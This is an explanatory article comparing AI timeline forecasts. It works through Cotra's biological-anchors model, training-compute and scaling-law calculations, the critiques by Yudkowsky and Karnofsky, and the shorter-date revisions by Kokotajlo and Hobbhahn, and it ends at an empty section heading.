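# Arguments for short AI timelines from training loss and capability trends, compared with biological anchors

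## Training compute, training loss and what a timeline forecast predicts

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI with a given ability will exist. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computing power, or compute, it would take to train such an AI. Her median date was about 2050. Other forecasters start from how well language models predict text, or from what AI systems can already do, and arrive at dates around 2030. Both sides assume that more compute makes better AI.

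### What a timeline forecasts

Most forecasters give a probability for each year and quote the median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Forecasts with similar medians can still differ widely. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, each gave a distribution for the arrival of what they call an Automated Coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, but Kokotajlo was 90% confident of arrival by April 2030, while Lifland reached that confidence only for October 2070. All three assumed that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

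Cotra's forecast concerns a different event, transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is based on effects, so a system could meet it and still lack many human abilities. AI would probably qualify if it could do most of the full-time jobs of 2016 at about the cost of human labour, or if it could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology of that importance. Cotra expressed the idea as a growth rate, telling Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that she meant growth ten times as fast as today's, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five.

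Cotra's model forecasts only the year in which a developer could attain the compute to train one model which, running in many copies, would have such an effect, according to a guide to her report by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. A developer might be able to afford the compute in one year, have the working system in another, and see the economy change in a third. Cotra told Filan that the system could come before the forecast year if several specialised models together did the job before anyone could afford the single large one, or after it if developers had the compute but lacked the data and training environments. The economic effect can also lag behind the system's abilities. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* observes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, a test made of realistic job tasks, while the economic impact of AI stayed muted.

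The definition of the milestone matters more when the forecast date is near. Writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2026, Cotra said that if someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast. She expected AI research to be able to continue, though poorly, with no humans at all within a couple of years, and human researchers to only get in the way about three years after that. The shortest forecasts of late 2026 also depend on the definition. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather have its AI researchers without any humans than the best human researchers without any AI. They give only a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Some of the gap between forecasts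 of 2027 and 2050 therefore exists because they refer to different events.

### Training compute

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a simple rule estimates the total:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

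Kaplan and colleagues explain the six in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Running the network on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards, the backward pass, takes about four more. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so

6 × (1.746 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP,

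which is the figure in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model. The rule leaves out one part of the network's work, the attention operation, which typically adds less than 10%. A machine doing 10^15 operations per second would need ten years to finish the run. (FLOP is an amount of work; FLOP per second, often written FLOP/s, is a speed.)

For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, *ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the rule to the active parameters only. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. It trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting every parameter would overstate its compute thirtyfold.

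### Next-token prediction, loss and perplexity

In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss on each token is its surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is zero if the model gave it a probability of 1.

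Suppose a language model is predicting the text "The train leaves at six tomorrow morning". After "The train leaves at", it gives "six" a probability of 1/8, then "tomorrow" 1/4 and "morning" 1/2. The surprise at each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the three surprises are 2.08, 1.39 and 0.69. Their average, 1.39, is the loss on those tokens, also called cross-entropy. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

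No model could bring the loss on such a text to zero, because nothing in "The train leaves at" settles whether the next word is "six" or "seven". Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, use a standard identity to split the loss in two:

loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, and even a perfect predictor would have this much loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is the reducible loss, the only part that better training can remove.

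### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from the size of the model, the amount of text or the compute. The one that most timeline arguments use comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

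L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal model and should equal the entropy of the text. A/N^α is what the model loses by having only N parameters, and B/D^β what it loses by training for a limited time on a limited sample. These last two terms make up the reducible loss. They shrink towards zero as N and D grow, while E stays put. Hoffmann and colleagues used the loss on the training text itself. That is a fair estimate of the loss on held-out text, which the model has not seen, as long as the corpus is larger than the amount a model reads.

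The constants they published were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again:

| | E | A | B | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The Hoffmann team confirmed that their original fitting program had stopped too early. The old constants imply that training on about 70 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a compute budget. The new constants give about 20, in line with the team's two other methods and the ratio they used for their own large model, Chinchilla.

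With the corrected constants, the formula gives the following losses for three model sizes on the kind of text that Hoffmann and colleagues used. Gopher is the older, larger model that they set out to beat.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.13 | 2.01 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
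| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Gopher and Chinchilla used roughly the same compute, but Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. Its total loss is only about 1% lower, but its reducible loss is 14% lower, so small changes in total loss can matter. Halving both reducible terms takes about seven times the parameters and seven times the text, and so about fifty times the compute. With the scaling law's original constants, it takes nearly ninety times the compute.

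Training loss depends on both the amount of compute and how developers divide it between parameters and text. Twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often go far above this ratio because a smaller model takes less compute to run after training. Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models listed in *ÜberWeb*, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 21,000 per parameter.

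Timeline arguments also extrapolate the formula far beyond the runs it was fitted to, where it is less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes Hoffmann and colleagues' full data set well, but that when it is fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions for the larger ones get worse as the gap in compute widens. Barnett and Besiroglu add that the constants apply only to the model design and data set that produced them. Loss is also a proxy for what people want from a model, as Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They fit test accuracy with a formula that has no floor like E, since a perfect score is possible in principle.

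### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Over time, developers also learn to reach the same level of performance with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. The step from Gopher to Chinchilla is a modest example. By the corrected formula, a model with 20 tokens per parameter would match Gopher's loss with about 46 billion parameters and 0.9 trillion tokens. Training it would take 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher by the same rule, so a better split between parameters and text would have halved the compute.

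Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a company trains with 10^24 FLOP, and its methods are ten times as efficient as those of some reference year, its effective compute is 10^25 FLOP in that year's terms. Effective compute figures therefore need a stated reference year. Cotra's compute requirements are based on the algorithms of 2020, so a developer with better methods would need far fewer actual operations to meet a requirement of 10^30 FLOP in her model. A single multiplier is a simplification, because a new method may save more on large runs than on small ones, or help with one kind of task and hardly at all with another.

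### Pretraining and post-training

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model produces its own answers, and training strengthens the tendencies that led to high-scoring ones.

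The number of operations per parameter per token depends on the training stage. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the usual six for pretraining but ten for reinforcement learning: two to generate the answer, two to compare it with a reference copy of the model and six to update the parameters. The Hoffmann formula does not cover reinforcement learning, which does not aim to match a body of text. Two models with the same pretraining loss can end up with quite different abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of recent progress, all still working in October 2026: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation while a model answers, and the surrounding software that lets it act as an agent. The pretraining loss directly reflects only the gains from pretraining.

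### A threshold and a rate

To turn any of these quantities into a date, a forecaster needs a threshold, the level at which the milestone arrives, and the rate at which AI approaches it. Cotra's threshold is an amount of training compute, and her rate combines algorithmic progress, cheaper hardware and growing budgets. Barnett and Besiroglu also estimate the required compute before the date, but they derive the compute from the loss.

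In the simplest model in the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, the forecast date depends more on the growth rate than on the threshold. For his inputs, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up multiple minus 1) doubled every five months. He set the threshold for an Automated Coder at a twentyfold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32-fold delays the date by less than four months, whereas a doubling time of ten months would delay it to early 2030. Cotra's threshold is far less certain. She told Filan that her estimates of the compute needed span about 22 orders of magnitude.

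## The biological-anchors forecast and its median of about 2050

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms and network designs, and then projected when a developer could afford it. In her forecast, the probability that someone can train such a model by 2040 is the probability that the largest budget will by then cover the required compute, which algorithmic progress reduces over time.

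Epoch AI's guide gives two reasons for focusing on compute. Many of the designs behind deep learning's success were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to use them. Scaling laws also suggested that larger training runs bring predictable gains.

Training one enormous model is a brute-force way to build AI. It needs no new idea, only far more of what developers were already doing in 2020. The date when training such a model becomes feasible is a soft upper bound on the date of transformative AI, since a cheaper method would produce it sooner. The bound is soft because brute force could fail, either for lack of data and training environments or because the methods of 2020 could not produce transformative AI at any scale.

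Nobody had trained anything close to a transformative model, so Cotra had no trend from which to estimate the computation required. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible with a finite amount of computation, and she calculated that amount in six ways, called the biological anchors. For three of them, she started from the brain's processing speed and estimated the computation needed to train a neural network of similar power. The other three start from a human lifetime, the genome and the whole of animal evolution.

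### From the brain to a training run

For the three neural-network anchors and the genome anchor, Cotra used the formula

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for a language model is three or four words. The calculation below is for the medium-horizon anchor, which she thought most likely, and uses a single middle value for each input.

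**Brain computation.** The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each fires about once a second. Cotra told Filan that the central estimate, from her colleague Joe Carlsmith, allows one to ten operations per firing, or about 10^15 FLOP per second in total. Neurons may also do complicated computation internally, but there are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so each would have to do about a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to change the total much. People who dispute the estimate usually suspect that it misses some of the brain's computation. Carlsmith looked into many such possibilities and found most of them implausible.

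Human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. Eyes have more megapixels than cameras and take less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves but cost far more to manufacture. From such comparisons, Cotra estimated that the model designs of 2020 were a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. She then subtracted one order of magnitude because a transformative model would not need all of the brain's abilities. The result is a model ten times as large as the brain, running at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second.

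A typical network performs 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time it runs, and Cotra expected a model working at human speed to run 0.1 to 10 times a second. Each parameter would then account for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per second. She chose a value towards the high end, about 30, because smaller models need less data, which gives developers a reason to limit the number of parameters. Dividing 10^16 FLOP per second by 30 gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly below her figure for the number of synapses in the brain.

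**Data.** She assumed that the number of data points grows as a power of the number of parameters. Experiments had given exponents from 0.37 to 1.39, and she settled on a median of 0.8:

1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6 × 10^14 data points,

or about two per parameter.

**Total.** In the medium-horizon anchor a typical data point takes 8.8 hours of subjective time, or 3.2 × 10^4 seconds. So training takes

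10^16 × (3.2 × 10^4) × (6 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP.

Cotra's median for this anchor is 3 × 10^34, about a seventh of that. She multiplied probability distributions instead of single values, and the median of such a product can differ from the product of the medians. Even the lower figure is about a hundred billion times the compute used to train GPT-3.

Only the first number in this calculation comes from the brain. The exponent for data comes from experiments on neural networks, and the allowance for inefficiency is an engineering judgement. The 8.8 hours is the middle of a range that Cotra described as somewhat arbitrary.

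### Effective horizon length

Those 8.8 hours are the effective horizon length: how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement. A language model gets feedback after every word. A StarCraft player finds out after about ten minutes whether it has won, and a student working on a hard problem may need an hour before checking the answer in the back of the book. In evolution, the feedback is whether an animal reproduced, which can take years. (METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures something else under the name "time horizon": the length of task that an AI can complete.)

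Cotra called the effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and split the range into three:

- short: 1 second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds
- medium: 17 minutes to 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours
- long: 12 days to 32 years, with a median of about a year

The median times per data point differ by a factor of a thousand, and the formula makes compute proportional to that time. A model that needs a year per data point instead of 8.8 hours therefore requires a thousand times as much compute.

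Cotra's argument for a long horizon begins with how slowly neural networks learn. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, whereas professional players need a few years. GPT-3 trained on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years. Cotra argued that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, because it would face jobs and research problems that its training had not covered. Nobody had designed a learning algorithm that efficient, and she doubted that anyone would soon. Training would therefore have to produce the ability inside the model, which researchers call meta-learning. Evolution did something similar over hundreds of millions of generations, most of them months or years long. If it took a generation to show which of two animals learned better, it may take a comparable amount of subjective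 time to show which of two models does.

Cotra's framework would also explain why no model in 2020 could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. Assuming a one-hour horizon and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, she estimated that training would have taken about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $200 million. She was not surprised that nobody had paid that much for a program that learns games. The lack of such a model is consistent with her framework, but it could also have other explanations, such as a basic weakness in the methods.

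There are also good reasons to expect a shorter horizon. Human supervisors can reward a step that looks promising without waiting years for the result, as parents praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them into long ones. Skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones, and the long-range part of a skill may be simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's system for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. It was mediocre at strategy, but its excellent fast combat was enough to beat people.

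Most training would mix short and long feedback, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fraction q of the data has the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains has the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Cotra leaned toward thinking that long horizons would dominate when she began her research, but she was very uncertain by the end. Different intuitions about this question seemed to explain much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

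### The lifetime, genome and evolution anchors

The lifetime anchor bases its estimate of training compute on the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP in total, only ten times the compute used for AlphaStar. Cotra raised this a thousandfold, to a median of 10^27 FLOP, partly because machine learning systems need much more experience than people and partly because babies are born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language.

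She then reduced the probability of low compute requirements in all the anchors, reasoning that if a transformative model had cost a few million dollars to train in 2020, some company would already have trained one. She ruled out requirements below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those up to 10^27, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median to 10^28. It removed about 10% from the short-horizon anchor and barely changed the others.

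The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized model and the long horizon but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through short genomes that grow into brains, rather than through all possible brains, and researchers might be able to do the same. Cotra was sceptical because networks in 2020 did 1 to 100 operations per parameter at each step, while this model would do millions. The idea also implied that a model that quickly learns video games should have cost less than $3 million, but several attempts at such learning had already failed. She found the genome more plausible as a hint about how much a model has to learn over long horizons.

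For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated the computation done by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that a typical one did about as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second. Together they would have performed 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

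| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

(Secondary accounts vary. Epoch AI's guide, for instance, gives the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, the reverse of Cotra's weights.)

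Each weight is the probability that the true requirement falls where that anchor puts it. Cotra regarded the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default because it assumes no shortcuts, and she thought there was an 80% chance that that much compute or less would be enough. She was 90% confident that as much compute as evolution used would be enough. AlphaStar's training run used less compute than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first animals with neurons. Evolution also used much larger populations than an efficient search would need, and its feedback was noisy, since animals often live or die by luck.

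Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the work and attracted almost all the criticism. Some critics thought the lifetime anchor would turn out right, while others doubted that less compute than evolution used would be enough. The median hardly moved from about 2050 when she gave all the anchors equal weight, or when she kept only the three neural-network anchors. But equal weights did change the probability of transformative AI within five or ten years of 2020 a good deal.

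### When a developer could afford it

Cotra forecast the available compute from the price of computation and the spending on the largest training run. She assumed that the price would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. She expected spending to be about $1 billion in 2025 and then to double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She based this ceiling on projects such as the Manhattan Project.

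Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained image-recognition models published between 2012 and 2019. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, with a limit that depended on the anchor. In a passage quoted by Alexander (2026) in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she reasoned that large groups of researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody can directly reduce the compute needed to train a transformative model that does not yet exist. She added that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the model. Later data showed that the growth rates she assumed were too low.

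Together, these rates multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year, or tenfold every two and a half years. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP on an optimistic estimate. After five years of cheaper hardware and better algorithms, a billion-dollar run in 2025 would therefore be equivalent to between 10^27 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms. The medium-horizon median is seven orders of magnitude higher. Closing that gap would take about eighteen years at a constant pace, and somewhat longer because growth slows as spending nears its ceiling. Until growth slows, raising the requirement tenfold delays the date by only two and a half years. The forecast can therefore put nearly half its probability before 2050 even though the requirement is spread over some 22 orders of magnitude.

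With all the anchors combined, the model's probability of transformative AI is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability cannot exceed 90% before 2100 because Cotra left a 10% chance that even evolution's compute would not have been enough with 2020 methods, and assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century. The median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050, though she considered medians from 2040 to 2080 defensible. She also thought the model's probabilities were too high for the early years, when regulation or other unforeseen obstacles could get in the way, and too low for the later ones, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post announcing the work, she described the particular estimates as "very much in flux".

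### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters, starting in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* projected human-level AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky agreed that such AI was very likely eventually, because human brains show that the problem has a solution, but he did not think anyone could predict the date from that. He observed that people had foreseen nuclear weapons without foreseeing that they would arrive in 1945.

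Yudkowsky's main argument is that evolution and human engineers search for intelligence so differently that the compute one needs is a poor guide to the compute the other needs. Engineers can understand why something works and redesign it, while natural selection can only build on what already exists. To know how much compute the first transformative system will need, a forecaster would have to know roughly how to build it, and that can't be learned from brains. Earlier forecasters had used the computation of a single brain, and Yudkowsky pointed out that Cotra's proposal called for about ten trillion times as much. With a multiplier that large, most of the estimate comes from something other than biology.

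Separately, he thought Cotra's dates were too late. He argued that if the methods of 2020 would succeed only around 2050, researchers would probably find better ones before then, and that a smooth curve for algorithmic progress would not capture such a change. He did not derive this view from the brain or any other measured quantity, so it does not yield a date that others could check as they can check Cotra's.

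Cotra had already told Filan what she thought had gone wrong with the older forecasts, which mostly fell between 2010 and 2030. The forecasters had asked when a computer as powerful as the brain would be cheap, but had left out the compute needed to find the program to run on it. Her estimate of training compute includes this, so she was not simply repeating Moravec's mistake. But the amount of compute needed depends on the effective horizon length, which nobody could measure.

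### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the model in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the criticisms of it. He thought it very unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI by brute-force training on long tasks. He expected narrow systems to become gradually broader as they attracted money, data and attention, with no single decisive training run. He also accepted that compute was probably not the only obstacle, but he thought the model could still help identify which forecasts would be surprising. On Cotra's projections, developers could afford enormous training runs by 2060, with models ten times the size of the brain, and they would have had forty years to solve the other problems. By 2100 they could afford as much computation as all the animals in history had performed.

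From this he drew probability ranges that he thought a reasonable person could defend. He put the probability of transformative AI by 2060 at 50%, but could understand someone who said 25% or 75%. For 2100 he said two in three, within a range from one in three to 90%. For 2036 he put it between 10% and 50%.

In December 2021 he argued, against Yudkowsky, that the differences between evolution and engineering do not refute the argument. An upper bound requires only that engineers will need no more computation than evolution did, which is easier to believe if, as Yudkowsky himself claims, engineers have insight and evolution does not. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that 10^41 FLOP is too large a bound to help much in choosing between 2030 and 2060. But the bound is still informative about the century as a whole, because Cotra's model gives roughly even odds of transformative AI by 2100 even if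 nothing works with less computation than the evolution anchor.

An upper bound on the compute required gives a latest likely date for AI, but it cannot rule out an earlier one. Karnofsky therefore needed other reasons to cap the probability of AI by 2036 at 50%: long-horizon training might be necessary, which would make it too expensive by then; fifteen years might be too short to assemble the data and environments; and he saw no particular reason to expect a new paradigm in that time. These doubts are reasonable, but they do not follow from the amount of computation in a brain. Someone who expects short-horizon training to be enough can accept Cotra's framework and still put most of the probability before 2036. Her median does not rule out an earlier date either, since she offered it as a best guess rather than a bound.

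Yudkowsky was therefore right that biology does not determine the date, and if the forecasts of late 2026 are correct, he was also right to expect AI before 2050. His reason for expecting it has held up less well. Alexander wrote in February 2026 that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to envision had appeared, and that progress had mostly followed the measurable trends Cotra relied on. But, as Alexander noted, Yudkowsky had argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or something else would replace it before 2050. The first now looks more likely, and it also implies an early date.

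The framework is also useful to people who reject its conclusion. A reader's review posted below *Draft report on AI timelines* recommends the report as the starting point for any discussion of timelines, because those who disagree can put in their own numbers. For example, someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the requirement and replace the rate of algorithmic progress with a rate of data collection. The resulting forecast may be no more accurate than Cotra's, but it shows which assumption is in dispute and by how many years changing it shifts the forecast.

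## Shorter dates from the same model with other inputs

Several researchers accepted Cotra's method but changed her numbers. Some lowered her estimate of the compute that a transformative model would need with 2020 methods. Others assumed faster improvement in algorithms and hardware and faster growth in budgets. Nobody can check the compute estimate until someone has built such a model, but there are now six years of data on the rates of improvement and growth.

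### What 10^35 FLOP could do with the methods of 2020

Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, wrote down his disagreements with Cotra's report. The one that affected the date most became *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021), where an OOM is an order of magnitude. He imagined that in 2016 all computers became a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match, and that researchers had until the end of 2020 to use them. DeepMind would then have trained its StarCraft system with 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23. In Cotra's terms, the chance that someone would have produced transformative AI is the probability that 10^35 FLOP or less is enough with 2020 methods. Her distribution put it at about 50%.

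Kokotajlo described five projects that could use such a budget. One is a version of AlphaStar the size of a human brain, whereas the real AlphaStar had about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses. Training it on all 30,000 games in the Steam online store, for as long on each as AlphaStar spent on StarCraft, would take about 10^34 FLOP and might teach it skills that carry over between games. Another is a language model with 10^17 parameters, trained on text, audio and video, whose copies would divide up tasks and check each other's work. A third would rerun evolution in a virtual world. Cotra estimated that evolution took 10^41 FLOP, so the rerun would need to be a million times as efficient, for instance by starting with large-brained animals and breeding directly for intelligence. Kokotajlo also suggested automated engineering with very detailed simulations, and a search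 through simulated brains built from incomplete scans.

Kokotajlo put the probability of success at 90%, and said it would be 99% if he trusted only his own reasoning. He worked through the effect on the date using 80%. He moved 30 percentage points of Cotra's probability from above 10^35 FLOP to below it, in proportion to what was already there. This multiplies each probability below that level by 80/50, so the year by which Cotra gave a 30% chance now has a 48% chance. That year is a little after 2040, which makes the median about ten years earlier than hers. Using 90% instead of 80% changes the median little, moving it from the year when Cotra's probability reaches 31% to the year when it reaches 28%. Kokotajlo thought the calculation conservative because it leaves a sharp drop in the distribution at 10^35 FLOP, and a smoother curve would put more probability on lower amounts.

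The five examples show how to spend 10^35 FLOP better than they show what abilities would result. In the comments, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pressed this point with a much smaller case, the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Using Kokotajlo's figure for compute per neuron, simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each takes 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which costs about $3, yet Shah knew of nobody who had produced a simulated worm as capable as a real one. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron, because their genes can specify every neuron individually, whereas a human brain has too many neurons for that and must rely on learning. He also considered simulated brains the least promising of his five projects, though still more likely than not to work. He later added that he saw perhaps a 20% chance of scaling laws leveling off within the next six orders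 of magnitude, which would hurt the language model as well.

A reader can accept the 90% and still expect a late date. The projects use most of the budget, so they are evidence that about 10^35 FLOP would be enough, and at Cotra's rates developers would not reach that amount for decades. An early date requires a good chance that much less would be enough. Kokotajlo thought there was such a chance. He was confident that transformative AI would arrive by 2030 if six extra orders of magnitude were enough, and he thought the same was probably true for eight. He also allowed for faster spending than Cotra did, perhaps a trillion dollars by 2030.

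### A requirement below the brain's

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would do ten times as much computation per second as a brain. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, argued that it might do less than a brain. People learn from a single life's experience, one moment at a time, whereas developers can give a model far more data and process it in parallel. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suspected that brains are large partly to make the most of scarce data, and that a brain with unlimited data could be smaller. The brain's tight energy budget is harder to interpret, since it could mean that evolution has already made brains very efficient.

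His best guess was a model with about a third of the brain's processing speed. In Cotra's formula a smaller model also needs less data, so training compute falls faster than model size. If data grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.8, training compute grows with the model's size to the power 1.8. Going from ten times the brain's processing speed to a third of it therefore cuts size by 1.5 orders of magnitude and training compute by 2.7. At Cotra's rates, that alone makes the date nearly seven years earlier.

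| | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's speed relative to the brain | 10 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2–3.5 | 1.3–1.6 | 1–1.3 |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Weight on lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Weight on short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% |
| Weight on medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% |
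| Weight on long horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| Weight on genome anchor | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Weight on evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| 10th percentile | 2032 | 2025 | before 2025 |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |
| 75th percentile | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 |

Hobbhahn assumed faster algorithmic progress than Cotra, partly because language models seemed to be improving faster than the image models she had relied on. Her estimate also left out software that gets more work from a given chip, such as compilers and programming libraries, as well as AI's own contribution to research. He nearly removed the genome anchor because he saw no plausible way to translate bytes of DNA into parameters. He cut the evolution anchor because the usual training method for neural networks is much more efficient than natural selection, and because engineers can build in what people already know.

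Hobbhahn made one change that pushed the dates later, expecting the price of computation to fall more slowly than Cotra did. He withdrew it in December 2023 because his figures were for 32-bit arithmetic, while developers had moved to less precise numbers and to chips with special circuits for multiplying matrices. With those included, hardware had been improving faster than Moore's law. By then his median for human-level AI was 2030 or earlier.

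He also thought Cotra had reduced the probability of low compute requirements too far, and suggested that a model like GPT-5 could be transformative, though this was not his central expectation. GPT-5 and its first successors did not change the economy on that scale. This is evidence against the low end of his distribution, but much weaker evidence against his median, which refers to when the compute would be available. He allowed up to four more years for someone to build the system and for it to affect the economy.

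Because the same model can produce 2052, 2036 or 2032, readers may suspect that people choose inputs to suit a date they already believe. Hobbhahn said he had collected his disagreements before seeing how they changed the date, and would have argued for a later one if that had been the result. The brain comparison still depends on judgement. Hobbhahn also warned that the model's forecasts were overconfident because it used fixed numbers instead of ranges for rates of progress. His own forecast, which allowed for wars, pandemics and economic crises, had a median of 2041.

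### Cotra's revision in 2022

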